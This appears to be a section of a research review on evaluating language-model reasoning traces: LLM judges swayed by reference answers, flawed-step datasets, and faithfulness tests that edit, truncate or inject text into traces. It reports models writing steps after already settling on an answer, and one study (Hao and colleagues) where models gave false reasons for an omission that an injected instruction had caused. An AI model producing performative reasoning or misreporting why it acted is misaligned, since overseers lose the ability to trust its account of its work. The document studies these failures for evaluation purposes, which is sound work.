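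Without the reference answer, the judges averaged 63.7%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 84.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash worst, at 52.5%. The choice of judge would greatly change a Level 2 report. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of the traces, which would give a verified solution rate of about 5%. Kimi K3 flagged 23.2%, which would give about 77%. The true rate, by the reference labels, was 55%. Even with the best judge, the reported rate would have been 65%, because it missed more than a quarter of the flawed traces. This strongly supports the recommendation by Nwadike and colleagues that benchmark builders supply a checker along with the questions.

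Evaluators often give the judge the reference answer to help it. Yeadon and colleagues tested what this does by giving the judges true and false reference answers, in each case labeled as known to be correct:

| Reference answer given to the judge | Compared with | Traces | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | No answer | Wrong answer | +29.9 points |
| The true answer | No answer | Right answer, error in the steps | −8.3 points |
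| The trace's own wrong answer | The true answer | Wrong answer | −65.9 points |
| The trace's own wrong answer | No answer | Wrong answer | −38.9 points |
| A wrong answer from another model | The true answer | Right answer, no error | +58.0 points |

Giving the judge the true answer raised average balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%. About a third of the gain came from fewer false alarms on clean traces, whose conclusions matched the reference. The rest came from traces with wrong answers, where a judge can compare the conclusion with the reference and infer that something went wrong without checking the steps. Knowing the answer did not help on the 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error. The measured decline of 8.3 points on those traces may not be real, since its 95% interval runs from −19.6 to +3.0.

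A program that checked only the final answers would do better than the average judge. Of the 107 traces that contained an error, it would flag the 83 with wrong answers (77.6%) and miss the 24 with right answers. It would also pass every trace without an error, giving it a balanced accuracy of 88.8%.

The experiments with false references show that the supplied answer can override what a judge finds in the steps. Without a reference, judges named exactly the right faulty step in 177 cases. When the researchers told the judges that the trace's own wrong answer was correct, they passed 98 of these 177. When given the true answer, they passed only two. Stronger judges were affected too. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces without a reference, but 19.2% when the reference matched the trace's error.

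A false reference also made judges report errors in clean traces. In 82.9% of these new false alarms, the judge blamed a specific intermediate step rather than the conclusion. A judge's objection to a specific step is therefore weak evidence of a real mistake.

A judge can reasonably rely on an answer that its instructions describe as known to be correct, but its verdict is then no longer an independent check of the steps. False reference answers also occur naturally. Of the 99 exam questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a faulty official answer. If a model reproduces one of these faulty answers, a judge with the answer key is likely to approve the derivation too.

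Evaluators should therefore withhold the reference answer from the judge and report the results for right-answer traces separately. A Level 2 report already includes accuracy, so if the judge relies on the answer, the report counts the same evidence twice. On right-answer traces alone, the eight judges averaged 58.6% balanced accuracy without the reference and 59.7% with it, not far above chance.

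The reference answer still helps find the cause of a known failure. When judges committed to a verdict and then received the true answer, they named the right faulty step in 41.8% of flawed traces, up from 26.1%. An evaluator can use the first response to calculate the score and the second to diagnose the error.

### Right answers with planted flaws

Withholding the reference does not fully solve the problem, because a strong model can work out the answer itself. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, studied this with a dataset called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions and created 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original answer. The flaws were of four kinds:

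- The problem lacks a fact that the solution uses.
- The steps are in a random order.
- An essential step is missing.
- The argument is circular and asserts the answer in academic-sounding language.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, without a reference answer. A model counted as detecting a flaw if it gave less than full marks. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. Each also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. On VAIR, their scores ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5 at 51.6%.

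Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems they received and detected 74.5% of the VAIR flaws. The drop from solving to grading was far smaller for people than for most models. The absolute scores are harder to compare because people received only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People were also stricter than the models, wrongly marking down 16.9% of the sound solutions, compared with at most 9.5% for any model. That strictness may explain some of their success on VAIR.

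The items with a missing step show that graders can disagree about what counts as an error. One problem describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution goes from 40 miles remaining after the first stop to 25 miles traveled between stops without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but attributed it to the student doing the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues count this grade as a failure.

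Every statement in that solution is true, and many teachers would accept it. It would also pass under Yeadon and colleagues' rules, which do not treat an omitted derivation as an error. Sun and colleagues told graders to take off marks for "logical leaps", but their six worked examples include scrambled steps and missing facts but no missing step. People scored close to chance on these items. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, the step after such a gap can be valid without being coherent, so evaluators should count gaps separately from false steps.

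The dispute affects the strongest judges most. VAIR has 228 items with a missing step. Even if o1 missed all of them, it also missed at least 521 of the other 773 items, or about two-thirds. By the same calculation, GPT-5 missed at least a third of the other items. Fable 5 missed only about 166 items in total, so all its failures could in principle be solutions with a missing step.

Some of the circular solutions are debatable too. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gives 20 trucks as the answer. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it does not contain. However, the solution does include the statement that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which confirms by substitution that 20 works but does not derive it.

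To test whether the right answer itself influences judges, Sun and colleagues intervened inside four models with public weights: GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. They started with flawed solutions that a model had passed. They added 1 to the final answer, ran the model on the altered solution, and saved its internal values at the position of the answer. Then they ran the model on the original solution with the saved values inserted at that position. The text still ended with the right answer, but the model processed it as if the answer were wrong. This reversed between 52.2% and 85.6% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

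This shows that the right answer helped cause the passing verdicts, but less clearly that it made the models overlook the flaws. A careful judge would also reject a solution whose final answer was off by 1, so a reversed verdict does not prove that the judge had begun to notice the bad step. Yeadon and colleagues isolated the effect better by leaving the whole trace unchanged, including its answer, and altering only what the judge believed the right answer to be.

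### Trained step scorers

The final answer may affect even process reward models, which are trained to score steps. Sun and colleagues tested three of them on VAIR, along with Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. The four models detected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flaws. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, flagged 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers and wrong reasoning, but only 67.8% of the solutions in VAIR. It caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps.

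One possible cause is the way developers label the training data. To avoid paying people to read every step, they often have a model continue a solution many times after a step and label that step with the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A step that contains a slip still scores 0.8 if eight of ten continuations recover from it. A scorer trained on such labels learns to predict whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. Sun and colleagues conjecture that this is the cause but did not test it. Step labels from people avoid the problem, and Nwadike and colleagues point to PRM800K, a large public collection of them for competition mathematics.

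### Instructions for a judge

If a language model has to judge the steps, its instructions matter a great deal. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human graders on proofs of Olympiad problems. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a prompt that demanded strict checking of each step reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected many correct proofs.

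The smaller models more often made the opposite mistake of accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes a judge supplied a missing justification and then approved the proof, much as DeepSeek-R1 did with the bicycle problem. Naik and colleagues found a prompt that uses this habit by asking the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

No single prompt caught every error, so they combined several. Their final method calls the judge twelve times, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialized ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs given the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

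Naik and colleagues chose the prompts and the threshold of eight by testing them on Olympiad proofs with known grades. An evaluator using the method on physics derivations or medical cases would need a sample from that field that experts have graded. The sample would need enough traces that reach the right answer through flawed steps to measure how many of them the judge misses.

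## Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

A checker can approve every step of a trace that the model never used. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. Validity and faithfulness can occur in any combination, as the dolphin problem shows:

| | The model relied on the steps | The model did not rely on the steps |
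|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | It counts 12 remaining remoras, works from that number and reaches 20% | It settles on 20% from memory, then writes correct working |
| Invalid steps | It miscounts 11 remaining remoras, works from that number and reaches 18.3% | It settles on 20% from memory, writes that 12 × 12 is 124, and answers 20% anyway |

A valid trace that produced the answer can be identical, word for word, to one written afterward, so no checker could tell them apart. To find out which one the model wrote, an evaluator has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting traces short and inserting mistakes. Experiments from 2026 apply the same idea to newer models, but their results are harder to interpret than one might expect.

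### Changing a step and predicting the answer

In the dolphin problem, the test would go like this:

1. Choose a step that the conclusion should rest on, such as "12 remoras remain".
2. Decide on a change, and write down which answer should follow. With 15 remoras, the combined length is 180 inches, or 15 feet, so the answer should be 25%.
3. Make the change and delete everything after it.
4. Let the model continue from the edited text as if it had written that text itself.
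5. Record whether it answers 25%.
6. Repeat the test with edits that should not matter, such as "12 remoras are still attached".

The deletion is necessary because a later line such as "12 × 12 = 144" would let the model copy the original result. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also recommend letting the model continue the same trace, because asking for the answer in a new message makes it easier for the model to start again from the question. Continuing the trace makes this less likely but still possible, since the question remains in the model's context.

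Evaluators should write down their prediction before they run the model. Otherwise they may be tempted to count any new answer as a success. In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose strict rules for such tests, though they have not yet published results. An edit may change only one claim, may alter at most about a fifth of the step's text, and must not give away the expected answer. A symbolic program or two independent validators must approve the edit before anyone sees the model's response. Evaluators drop any edit that fails these checks and do not count it against the trace.

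### The intervention faithfulness rate

Nwadike and colleagues summarize such tests with the intervention faithfulness rate (IFR). Let N be the number of problems and Iⱼ the set of edits for problem j. Let fⱼᵢ be 1 if edit i on that problem changes the answer as expected, and 0 if it does not. Then

IFR = (1/N) Σⱼ [(1/|Iⱼ|) Σᵢ fⱼᵢ]

Suppose an evaluator tests three problems and sees the expected change after both edits to the first, after one of four edits to the second, and not after the only edit to the third. The shares are 1, 0.25 and 0, so the IFR is 1.25/3, or about 0.42. If the edit to the third problem had produced the expected change, the IFR would have been 0.75. Evaluators should therefore make several edits to each problem and report how many they made.

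An IFR of 0.42 means little without a control rate, which is how often the answer changes after edits that should not matter. A model's answers can vary from run to run, and any edit may change them. If harmless rewordings change the answer 35% of the time, instability could explain most of the 42%, but if the rate is 2%, the content of the edited steps is a much better explanation.

The control matters most when the evaluator's definition of success is loose. Nwadike and colleagues count an edit as successful if it makes performance worse in the expected way, so a model that becomes confused can score well. Predicting an exact number reduces this risk, since a confused model will rarely answer 25% by chance. But in a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that switches to another option at random will pick the predicted one a third of the time.

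In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models on an artificial task to link their explanations to their claims. They then replaced the internal values the models had computed for an explanation with values from a different one. The claim changed in 73% to 89% of cases, but it also changed in 31% of cases in a model without the special training. Compared with that baseline, the training accounts for only 42 to 58 percentage points.

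A harmless edit can also be hard to find. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tried seven kinds of edit on nine open models. Paraphrasing the trace kept its meaning but lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting false facts or wrong steps did. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", and the models continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in ordinary traces, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase.

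Control edits should also be made at the same points in the trace as the real edits. Jia and Mu found that misleading edits a quarter of the way through a trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for edits three quarters of the way through. Comparing early edits with late controls would therefore exaggerate the effect of the edits' content.

### Finding where the answer becomes fixed

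Evaluators can also test dependence by cutting the trace short and asking for the answer at once, which requires no written edits. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the trace after every sentence. They tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it) on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. At each cut they recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary.

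The answer usually became fixed suddenly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The Gemma model often settled on its answer after only 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before that point, in some traces, the model gave other answers with high confidence and later abandoned them. Those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer, which suggests that the early text contributed to the final answer.

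Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME by up to 5 in either direction:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

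The early text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When Scalena and colleagues changed the early numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they changed the late numbers, they left the early text intact. Changing half of the late numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the model was using that part of the trace even though the original late text had not changed the answer.

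A reasoning step can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer. If a model recalculates a sum and gets the same result, its answer stays the same, but the recalculation could have exposed a mistake and changed the answer. A truncation test would classify this successful check as unnecessary because the test shows when the answer stopped changing, which is not quite the same as when the remaining text stopped being useful.

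The boundary's location also depends on which traces the experiment includes. Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that the model could answer correctly without a trace, and every trace that did not substantially raise the model's confidence. Their figures therefore leave out the easy problems, on which the answer may be fixed before the first sentence of the trace.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied how training affects whether a model's answer depends on its trace. They cut each trace after every token, measured how much the probability of the model's answer differed from its probability with the full trace, and averaged the differences to get a score. Then they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only right answers. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18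 tasks.

A low score can mean that the model had its answer before it wrote anything. It can also mean that the model worked out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spent the rest checking it, because every later cut then adds almost nothing to the average. A second experiment makes the first explanation more likely for many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without reasoning. This version did about as well as the original, or better, on tasks where the original traces had scored low and another model could not recover the answer from them.

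### Steps written after the model has settled

With truncation, researchers infer the model's state from the answers it gives when interrupted. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, instead used the internal values of nine open models on seven benchmarks to estimate, after each step, the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They compared this estimate with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches their detectors flagged, 58.0% were at steps where the estimate hardly changed while the trace continued.

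The 61.9% figure is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a student who sees the answer early but states it only after showing the working would also produce mismatches. The text measure is also crude. It looks for the correct answer anywhere in the trace so far, so a short answer such as "4" could appear by chance before the model has concluded anything.

Replacing text gave stronger evidence. When Li and colleagues replaced the steps written after the model had apparently settled on an answer, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighboring or randomly chosen steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting a trace at one of those later, post-answer steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, but this is less informative because any late cut leaves the model with more of the trace.

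The traces can still be useful despite these results. In the same experiments, traces tended to raise accuracy most on the benchmarks where internal and written timing agreed least, although one planning benchmark accounts for much of that pattern. A model may need the first part of a trace to find the answer, then keep writing long after finding it.

### Misleading steps and injected instructions

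Jia and Mu tested whether particular content in a trace controls the answer. They took traces that had led to right answers, made one step misleading, cut everything after it and let the model continue. They classified 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model. The model ended with a wrong answer in 27.8% of them, openly corrected the error in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3%.

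The edits led to wrong answers more often on tasks that were harder for the model. This happened in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu conclude that the model's answers come to depend on its traces as difficulty rises. The trend is convincing because it also holds among 29 MMLU subjects with the same question format and the same kinds of edit. Wrong answers there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

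The size of the effect is less certain. The automatic labels put the share of wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard at 44%, but people who relabeled a random sample of the continuations put it at 24%. All seven kinds of edit were also misleading, so there is no error rate for harmless edits to compare with. Models are less stable on hard problems, and some of the wrong answers might have followed any edit, even a harmless one. However, the continuations with wrong answers reused more of the planted words than the others did, which suggests that the content of the edits had some effect.

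The choice of edit can matter as much as the choice of task. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of edit. But on one set of multistep arithmetic problems, changing a number led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, while misleading claims in words did so 18.6% of the time. An evaluator who only changed numbers would therefore report much greater dependence on the trace than one who only used misleading claims, even with the same model and problems.

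Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added an instruction to the trace instead of changing a step. They asked DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. When the trace was left unchanged, each model included the expected name, Einstein in this example, more than 99% of the time. Hao and colleagues then added a sentence to the trace saying that the model should avoid Einstein, with either an absurd reason or a plausible one. They collected 45,000 lists over 50 such questions, 15,000 with unchanged traces and 30,000 with an added sentence.

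| Model | Expected item included, untouched trace | With an absurd reason to avoid it | With a plausible reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The experiment did not include irrelevant sentences as a control, but general disruption is an unlikely explanation for such a large drop in the one item that the sentence named. The result shows that text in a trace can control an answer. It doesn't show that the models' own steps normally do, because an order to leave out Einstein is much more forceful than an ordinary intermediate result. Lists of favorites also have no correct answer, so a model has little reason to resist. (When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave some other reason, which is a finding about disclosure.)

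### When a good reasoner scores low

The main objection to the IFR is that it penalizes models for correcting mistakes. Suppose a model reads "15 remoras remain", writes "wait, a quarter of 16 is 4, so 12 remain", and answers 20%. The evaluator predicted 25%, so the edit counts as a failure, even though a careful person would also have corrected the mistake.

Models often recover from edits to their traces. Von Recum and colleagues selected mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine of their models could solve, then sampled eight continuations after each edit. In most settings, most continuations still reached the right answer on nearly all problems. After one edit inserted a Wikipedia passage about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. The two strongest models kept more than 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps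 separated by some reasoning, so their IFR would be close to zero.

In a self-contained problem like the dolphin problem, every intermediate result follows from the question, so any edit to the trace that should change the answer also contradicts the question. The "expected" change is therefore the one we should see if the model relies on its trace without checking it.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting open corrections separately. Here are two imaginary models, each tested with 100 edits spread evenly over the problems:

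| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the predicted answer | 20 | 20 |
| Openly corrected the edit | 70 | 0 |
| Gave the original answer without comment | 10 | 80 |
| IFR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share with the predicted answer, leaving out open corrections | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Both models have the same IFR, but model A evidently reads its trace closely, while model B mostly ignores the edited step. The last row shows this difference, but only if the evaluator can identify corrections reliably. When Jia and Mu gave a judge model four different sets of instructions, the share of right-answer continuations it classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people applying the same definitions agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500, so evaluators should check the judge's labels against human ones.

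A model that silently returns to its original answer may have settled on that answer before the edited step, or it may have worked out the step again without writing it down. Jia and Mu point out that a trace could also accurately record an internal calculation that doesn't need the text. In that case the trace would be faithful by Nwadike and colleagues' definition, but editing it wouldn't change the answer. The IFR measures whether the answer depends on the written steps, so a low value doesn't prove that those steps misdescribe the computation.

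Removing a step instead of changing it has a similar weakness, since the model may be able to rebuild the step from the remaining text. If an evaluator deletes "12 remoras remain", the model can subtract 4 from 16 again almost immediately. The test is more informative when the missing result is hard to recompute. If the evaluator deleted the count of 1,800 pairings in the AIME problem about paired letters, the model would probably have to write out the derivation again, which the evaluator could see.

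Edits that don't contradict the question avoid the repair objection more completely. Nwadike and colleagues suggest altering a tool result. For example, the dolphin problem could leave out the dolphin's length and have the model look it up. If the evaluator makes the lookup return 60 feet in one run and 40 in another, the answers should be 20% and 30%. Nothing in the question indicates which length is right, so good reasoning and dependence on the trace lead to the same answer.

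### When a poor reasoner scores high

A model that copies whatever number it finds will get an excellent IFR. Suppose the edited trace says "500 remoras remain", although there were only 16 to begin with. A model that uses this number will calculate 6,000 inches, or 500 feet, and answer 833%. If the evaluator predicted 833%, the edit counts as a success. The answer does depend on the trace, but the model has failed to detect that 500 remoras can't remain from 16.

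The experiments by Jia and Mu suggest that this could distort comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 41.6% of the original problems and gave wrong answers after 57.2% of the edits. Gemma-2-9B-IT solved 67.5% and gave wrong answers after 27.8%. If evaluators counted each wrong answer as an expected change, Llama would look about twice as faithful despite being less accurate. Training also affects the results. A small DeepSeek model trained on reasoning traces gave wrong answers after at most 16.8% of the edits on any of the three benchmarks, although it solved fewer of the original GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard problems than either of the other models.

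An evaluator can use two sets of edits to distinguish dependence on the trace from uncritical acceptance of it. The first set contains changes that a sound reasoner should accept, such as a different lookup result, and the second contains changes it should reject, such as a count of 500 remaining remoras. A model that follows the first set and corrects the second both uses and checks its trace. Averaging the results from the two sets into one rate would hide this pattern.

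### Traces the model would not have written

An edited trace may also show how a model handles strange text rather than how it normally reasons. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" and planted them in other models' traces. In one case, the error led to a conclusion of $20 in the trace, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. With planted errors, three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters reached a wrong conclusion in the trace but gave the right final answer on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. With unedited traces, they did this on at most 1.9%.

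Those figures exaggerate the contrast, because the models' own traces rarely reached a wrong conclusion. Among the traces that did, the final answer was right in about 7% to 11%, still far below the rate for planted errors. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from difficulty, since a model makes its own errors on problems it finds hard, while Phan and colleagues planted errors in problems that the models could mostly solve.

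Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect planted errors internally and correct them without saying so. The pattern persisted when they hid the question, so the models were not just solving the problem again from the beginning. The corrupted trace may still have contained enough correct information to rebuild the answer, a problem that also affects tests that delete steps.

A model might recognize the tampering and change its behavior. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could tell when their traces had been changed. Without a warning that this might have happened, the models did no better than chance. With the warning, they usually did only slightly better. When told that a step had been inserted, they located an irrelevant one 42.5% to 89.5%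 of the time, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step.

This is reassuring about deliberate changes of behavior, at least for these models. But it doesn't show that edited traces are natural, because a model can react to unusual wording without being able to report it. The paraphrases by von Recum and colleagues had this effect. Evaluators can limit the problem by changing the model's own text as little as possible and by taking planted errors from mistakes the same model has made elsewhere.

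### What each test requires

The tests need different kinds of access, and an evaluator who only sends questions and reads answers can run few of them:

| Test | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Cutting a trace short | The original trace, and a way to stop the reasoning and request an answer |
| Editing a step | The original trace, and a way to make the model continue from altered text |
| Injecting a sentence | A way to place text inside the trace |
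| Estimating when the model settled from its internal values | The model's weights, or equivalent access to its internal values |
| Altering a tool result | Control over what the tool returns |

Anyone with enough computing power can run these tests on an open-weight model. Developers of leading closed models generally hide the raw traces and, according to Napa and colleagues, did not let outside users supply the beginning of a trace as of May 2026. Nearly all the evidence on dependence therefore comes from open models, many of them small. This evidence is a poor guide to how strongly the best models of late 2026 depend on what they write.

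If a developer hides the trace, altering a tool result is the most useful test left. An evaluator who runs the search engine or database can change what it returns without seeing or editing anything else. A changed answer shows that the tool result affected the answer, but not that the model used the steps it wrote in between.

A tester can also ask the model to include its working in the visible answer. The tester then edits that working and sends it back in a new message. This tests how the model treats text from a user, which may differ from how it treats its own trace. Hao and colleagues found that when an instruction to leave out an item was in the user's message, the model described the omission as the user's request, but when the same instruction was inside the trace, the model treated the omission as its own decision.

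Only the developer or an evaluator with special access can measure an IFR for the hidden trace. To make the result interpretable, whoever measures it would need to publish examples of the edits, the predictions recorded beforehand, the control rate, and the number of edits the model openly corrected.

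## Testing whether effort and conclusions respond to the problem

Outsiders usually lack the access needed to edit a model's trace, but they can often change the problem to test whether the model adapts its work to the task. If reasoning is a search, as Nwadike and colleagues define it, a model that reasons should take more steps when the solution is further away and stop once it reaches the goal.

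### Accuracy at several budgets

To see how much working a model needs, Nwadike and colleagues suggest measuring its accuracy under several limits on steps or tokens. At each limit b, the evaluator cuts the trace off, takes the model's answer, and records the share of right answers, Acc(b). These accuracies together form the anytime profile. With K limits, the area under the profile is their average:

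AUC = (1/K) Σₖ Acc(bₖ)

A high area is meant to reward models that reach right answers in few steps, but it also rewards models that need no steps because they remember the answers. The figures below are invented, and "old" problems are ones that have been public for years:

| Model and problems | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls answers, old problems | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
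| Searches, old problems | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Searches, easier half | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Searches, harder half | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Recalls answers, fresh problems | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Searches, fresh problems | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

On the old problems, the model that recalls answers has a much higher summary number (the area), although the searching model is more accurate at the largest limit and is the only one that benefits from its working. The area also depends on which limits the evaluator picks. Adding a limit of 8,000 tokens would raise the searching model's area to 0.68 if it still scored 0.95 there.

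Splitting the profile by difficulty is more informative. The searching model needs 1,000 tokens to solve 90% of the easier half and 4,000 to solve 90% of the harder half, as the definition predicts. The measure of difficulty has to come from outside the model, such as the length of the shortest solution or the time people take. If the evaluator sorted problems by the model's own trace lengths, the "harder" problems would have longer traces by definition.

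A flat profile could mean that the model recalled the answers, or that it is capable enough to solve every problem within the first 500 tokens. Fresh problems can distinguish the two, because the model's score would stay near 0.90 if it solves problems quickly but drop if it relied on contamination.

A developer's effort setting is not a reliable substitute for a token limit. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic problems, the traces were about the same length at all three settings. Accuracy could therefore stay flat across those settings because the amount of work hardly changed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more effort made no significant difference on two tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe. Studies that report no difference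 between effort settings should also give the average trace length at each one.

### Stopping too early or too late

When a problem has a clear finishing point, evaluators can measure the early-stopping rate, which is the share of attempts that end before the goal, and the late-stopping rate, which is the share that continue after reaching it. In the AIME problem about paired letters, a model stops early if it counts only the 1,800 pairings with G in first place and answers 40/231, and late if it reaches 128/693 and then works through three more methods.

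Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 20 stop before reaching the goal, 50 stop on reaching it and 30 continue past it. The early-stopping rate is 20%. The late-stopping rate is 30% of all attempts, or 37.5% of the 80 that reached the goal, so a report has to state which denominator it uses. Attempts that hit the token limit belong in a separate category because the limit cut them off. A quick check after reaching the answer may be worth the extra tokens, but further work that replaces a right answer with a wrong one is a failure.

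Puzzles are well suited to this because a program can check whether the goal has been reached. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers prompted models to list every move for each solution they considered, so that a simulator could find where in the trace a correct solution appeared.

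On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early but kept exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. With one to four disks, the solutions it considered tended to get worse as the trace went on. With five to seven, they improved slightly, and with eight or more, almost none were correct.

### Do traces get longer on harder problems?

Models' effort and conclusions often do respond to the problem. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study in which Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem. The models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang report that for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between people's time and the model's tokens averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem and reached 0.97 between kinds. The 0.97 is based on only seven averages, so the 0.57 is better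 evidence that the model responds to individual problems.

Hu and Wang also summarize the dispute that followed. Vankov and colleagues found that the effort setting barely changed gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on five of six tasks, and that models wrote long traces even for "2 + 2". They suspected that the models had learned to be verbose. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match in effort is real but does not imply a shared algorithm.

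To test the verbosity explanation, Hu and Wang compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums with and without carrying. They made 16 comparisons at each of three effort settings. The harder problems drew more tokens in all 16 at two settings and in 15 at the other. The setting hardly affected the length of the traces, so the 48 comparisons are not independent, and it is not surprising that the correlation with human times stayed the same across settings. Some of the contrasts are also easy to explain, because a problem with more numbers or digits takes more tokens just to copy out. Carrying is a better test, since it makes a sum harder without making the question longer. On problems written in digits, gpt-oss-120b wrote significantly more at all three settings when it had to carry, but the smaller model did not.

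Trace length could also correlate with difficulty because easier problems are more familiar to the model. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 500,000 mazes generated by a single method, each with a record of the search algorithm A* solving it. The model solved 80% of new mazes of the same type, and its traces tended to be longer where A* needed more steps. That relationship disappeared on mazes generated by a quite different method, because trace length depended on how much a maze resembled the training data. This model learned to imitate search records, so the result is weak evidence about large models trained with rewards for right answers, but it shows why an evaluator should check whether length still follows difficulty on unfamiliar types of problem.

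A model can also become more accurate without adapting its effort to the difficulty of the problem. *m2sv* (2026) tests whether models can match a map to a street-level view. Gemini 3 Pro wrote steadily more as the examples got harder for people. Small Qwen3-VL-8B models with extra training for the task became more accurate but still wrote about the same amount on every example.

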